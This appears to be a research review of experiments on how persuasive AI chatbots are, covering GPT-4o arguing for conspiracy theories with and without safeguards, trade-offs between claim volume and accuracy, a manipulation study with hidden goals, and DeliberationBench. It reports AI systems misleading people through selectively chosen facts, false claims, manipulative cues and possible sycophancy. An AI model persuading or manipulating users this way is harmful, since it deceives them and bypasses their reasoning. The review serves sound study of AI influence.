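A chatbot that persuades people with apparent facts can also persuade them of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only people whose confidence was between 25% and 75%. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The three studies used different versions of the model. Another AI system checked the claims and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100.

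| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Accuracy of claims for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 and 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 and 89 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 and 91 |

When the model was free to mislead, it raised belief in one group about as much as it lowered belief in the other. Both groups might still have updated correctly on what they heard. As with the invented sleep trial, checking this would require separate warranted posteriors, one based on what people could have known and one based on the checked facts, and the published averages don't provide either.

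The AI could mislead people with accurate claims as well as false ones. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which it argued for a theory, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. The researchers think the AI was selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Neither fact-checking each claim nor using a face-value benchmark would detect this.

Because the AI's side was assigned at random, the experiments also allow a rough version of the simplest sequence test, which checks whether beliefs change by zero on average. With the two groups in each study weighted equally, the average change was +0.8 points with the safeguards removed, −0.5 with the standard model, and −3.2 when the model had to be accurate. The first two results, from models that were free to mislead, are close to zero, while the accurate model moved people towards disbelief. Part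 of that shift arose because the accurate model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and sometimes debunked it instead. But participants probably also started out too favourable to these theories, so accurate information lowered their belief, and failing the test may be a sign that they learned something.

In the study with the safeguards removed, participants also rated the AI's arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.1 compared with 3.8 on a five-point scale). This is a good reason not to use listeners' ratings of an argument as the outside benchmark.

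### More claims and less accuracy

The largest of these experiments, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. These results cannot be converted into likelihood ratios because agreement ratings are not probabilities.

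The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies. Focusing on facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

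But more information often meant less accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other strategies to 62% when it had to focus on information. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (nearly seven) would be inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

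The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. However, this was a weak test because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More convincingly, across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

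Being persuaded more by a larger number of claims is rational only if each claim adds evidence, and twenty claims from one report may add little more than a single claim would. To apply the benchmark, researchers would have to ask about the predictions behind each policy and have raters judge the claims together.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide more evidence that quantity matters. They compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI moved agreement 4.6 points further than the debaters, with replies that averaged 294 words compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

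This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where shorter replies did no harm. But the brief AI in that study still wrote an average of 588 words per conversation, and the study could have missed a loss of 4 points. Besides, matching human debaters doesn't show that an AI changes beliefs rationally, because listeners may over-update in response to the debaters too.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with information cards

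In the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants read cards that, like the AI, argued for one side, which is a more demanding comparison than an unrelated chat. Those in the policy task, for example, read six arguments for a proposal or six against it. The difference between the AI and control groups is therefore closer to the effect of delivery alone, although an AI that can answer questions may also supply better evidence than six fixed cards.

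Both versions of the AI had a hidden goal. One had instructions to use manipulative cues, and the other had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The researchers used odds ratios to compare switching to the side the AI favoured with switching to the side the cards favoured.

| Subject | AI with instructions to manipulate | AI with only the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 |
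| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 |

These numbers are odds ratios that compare how many people switched in each group. They don't measure the strength of anyone's evidence, as a likelihood ratio would. In the finance task, 35% of card readers who could have switched did so, compared with 65% of those who talked to the manipulative AI. The odds of switching were 0.54 and 1.87, and dividing the second by the first gives 3.44. The participants' ratings weren't probabilities either, but measured support for a policy, the share of an investment or a preference between two supplements. Even if they had been probabilities, a person who went from 49% to 51% would count as switching with an implied likelihood ratio of only 1.08, while a person who went from 10% to 49% would not count despite a ratio of 8.6.

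Comparing the two versions of the AI is more useful for studying manipulation than comparing them with the cards. In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8% of the other's, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, so the extra cues seem to have added little. In the health task, the manipulative version made more people switch than the other version or the cards. The researchers analysed cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear what caused this difference.

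The health task could easily have included a Bayesian benchmark. Its designers invented the supplements and told participants, for instance, that one sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users. They could have asked how likely a random user was to fall asleep that quickly. If a conversation frightened or flattered people without adding evidence and moved their answers away from 90%, they would clearly be wrong, and the cards would show how often people make that error anyway.

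### Deliberative polls as a rival standard

DeliberationBench, a test by Hewitt and colleagues, doesn't require likelihoods because it compares the influence of AI with that of deliberative polls. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, acted as discussion partners with minimal instructions, and 4,088 participants rated proposals from 0 to 10. Across 65 proposals, the shifts in participants' ratings correlated with the polls' average shifts, both for questions about American politics and for questions about how chatbots should behave. The control group, which discussed travel, showed no such correlation.

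The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinion (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. That rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group, so it is only weak evidence that the AI drove people apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the conversations did not bring people together, but they did not test this.

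DeliberationBench has a clear advantage over a Bayesian benchmark on questions of value. No evidence has a likelihood ratio for "The government should fund the supplement", but a deliberative poll can still show how opinion changes after balanced briefings and discussion. People don't have to agree on the right answer, only that the process was fair. They may still dispute its fairness, because experts choose the briefing material. If the experts left out seven unfavourable trials, a chatbot that did the same would score well against the poll.

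DeliberationBench is much weaker at identifying which individuals the AI influenced badly. Suppose a chatbot flatters half its users into raising their support for a proposal by 2 points and the other half into lowering it by 2. The average doesn't change, so the result would match a poll in which nobody changed their mind. Measuring the spread of opinion might reveal the problem, but not which users had good reasons to change their minds. The correlation also ignores the overall size of the shifts. If support for three proposals shifted by +1, 0 and −1 in the polls and by +3, 0 and −3 with a chatbot, the correlation would still be perfect.

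DeliberationBench is easy to use where a suitable poll exists, since researchers need only ratings from before and after the conversation. But polls are expensive to run and go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on issues such as immigration, where the relevant information had changed since the last poll. The Bayesian benchmark works for any factual claim, but someone has to estimate the likelihoods. A study could use both, applying the Bayesian benchmark to the predictions behind a policy and comparing support for the policy with a poll.

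A chatbot may also differ from a poll because it is better informed. If it tells people about an important trial that the poll's briefing left out, it could move them in the opposite direction and be right to do so. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time and advise against training models to match the polls.

### What people would believe on reflection

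A deliberative poll is one version of a more general standard for judging influence, which is whether people would accept the result under better conditions for thinking, such as having more time, hearing from the other side or learning how the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This standard covers values as well as facts, and it lets people judge the influence on them by their own criteria. Some of the persuasion experiments already test parts of it.

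The fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months, whereas only about 40% of the effect of political conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. How long a change lasts is different from whether it would survive reflection, since a person may keep a false belief because nobody corrects it, or lose a justified one because they forget the argument.

Learning a chatbot's motives is evidence about how it selects its arguments, so a Bayesian might rightly move less. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before a persuasive conversation and, in one study, also told some participants about the model's specific motives. As its title indicates, the intervention reduced the AI's influence.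 That alone doesn't show that the warning improved anyone's judgement, because a warning can also make people ignore good evidence. To tell this apart from justified caution, researchers could give the warning before conversations with strong evidence and before ones with worthless evidence.

People can also learn about the influence afterwards. After an AI had raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told them that it might have misled them, and a second AI corrected the false claims. In the study with the AI's safeguards removed, belief then fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. These participants evidently did not stand by the change from the first conversation. But the second AI was also persuading them with new evidence, so the drop was not purely the result of reflection.

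This standard has a general problem with new evidence. The user who heard about three favourable trials was right to put the chance that the supplement works at 77%, and would have been right to put it at 6% after hearing about all ten. Her change of mind would show that the chatbot had left out the other seven trials, not that it had bypassed her reasoning. A test for bypassed reasoning has to improve the conditions without changing the evidence. For example, the participant who went from 30% to 70% after hearing about the sleep trial could reread the chatbot's argument the next day, with the compliments removed, and answer again.

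If she then says 46%, something about the original conversation probably moved her belief too far. If she still says 70%, her belief meets the reflective standard but not the outside benchmark. She may have anchored on her first answer, or she may think the trial is stronger evidence than it is, an error that a quiet reread won't correct.
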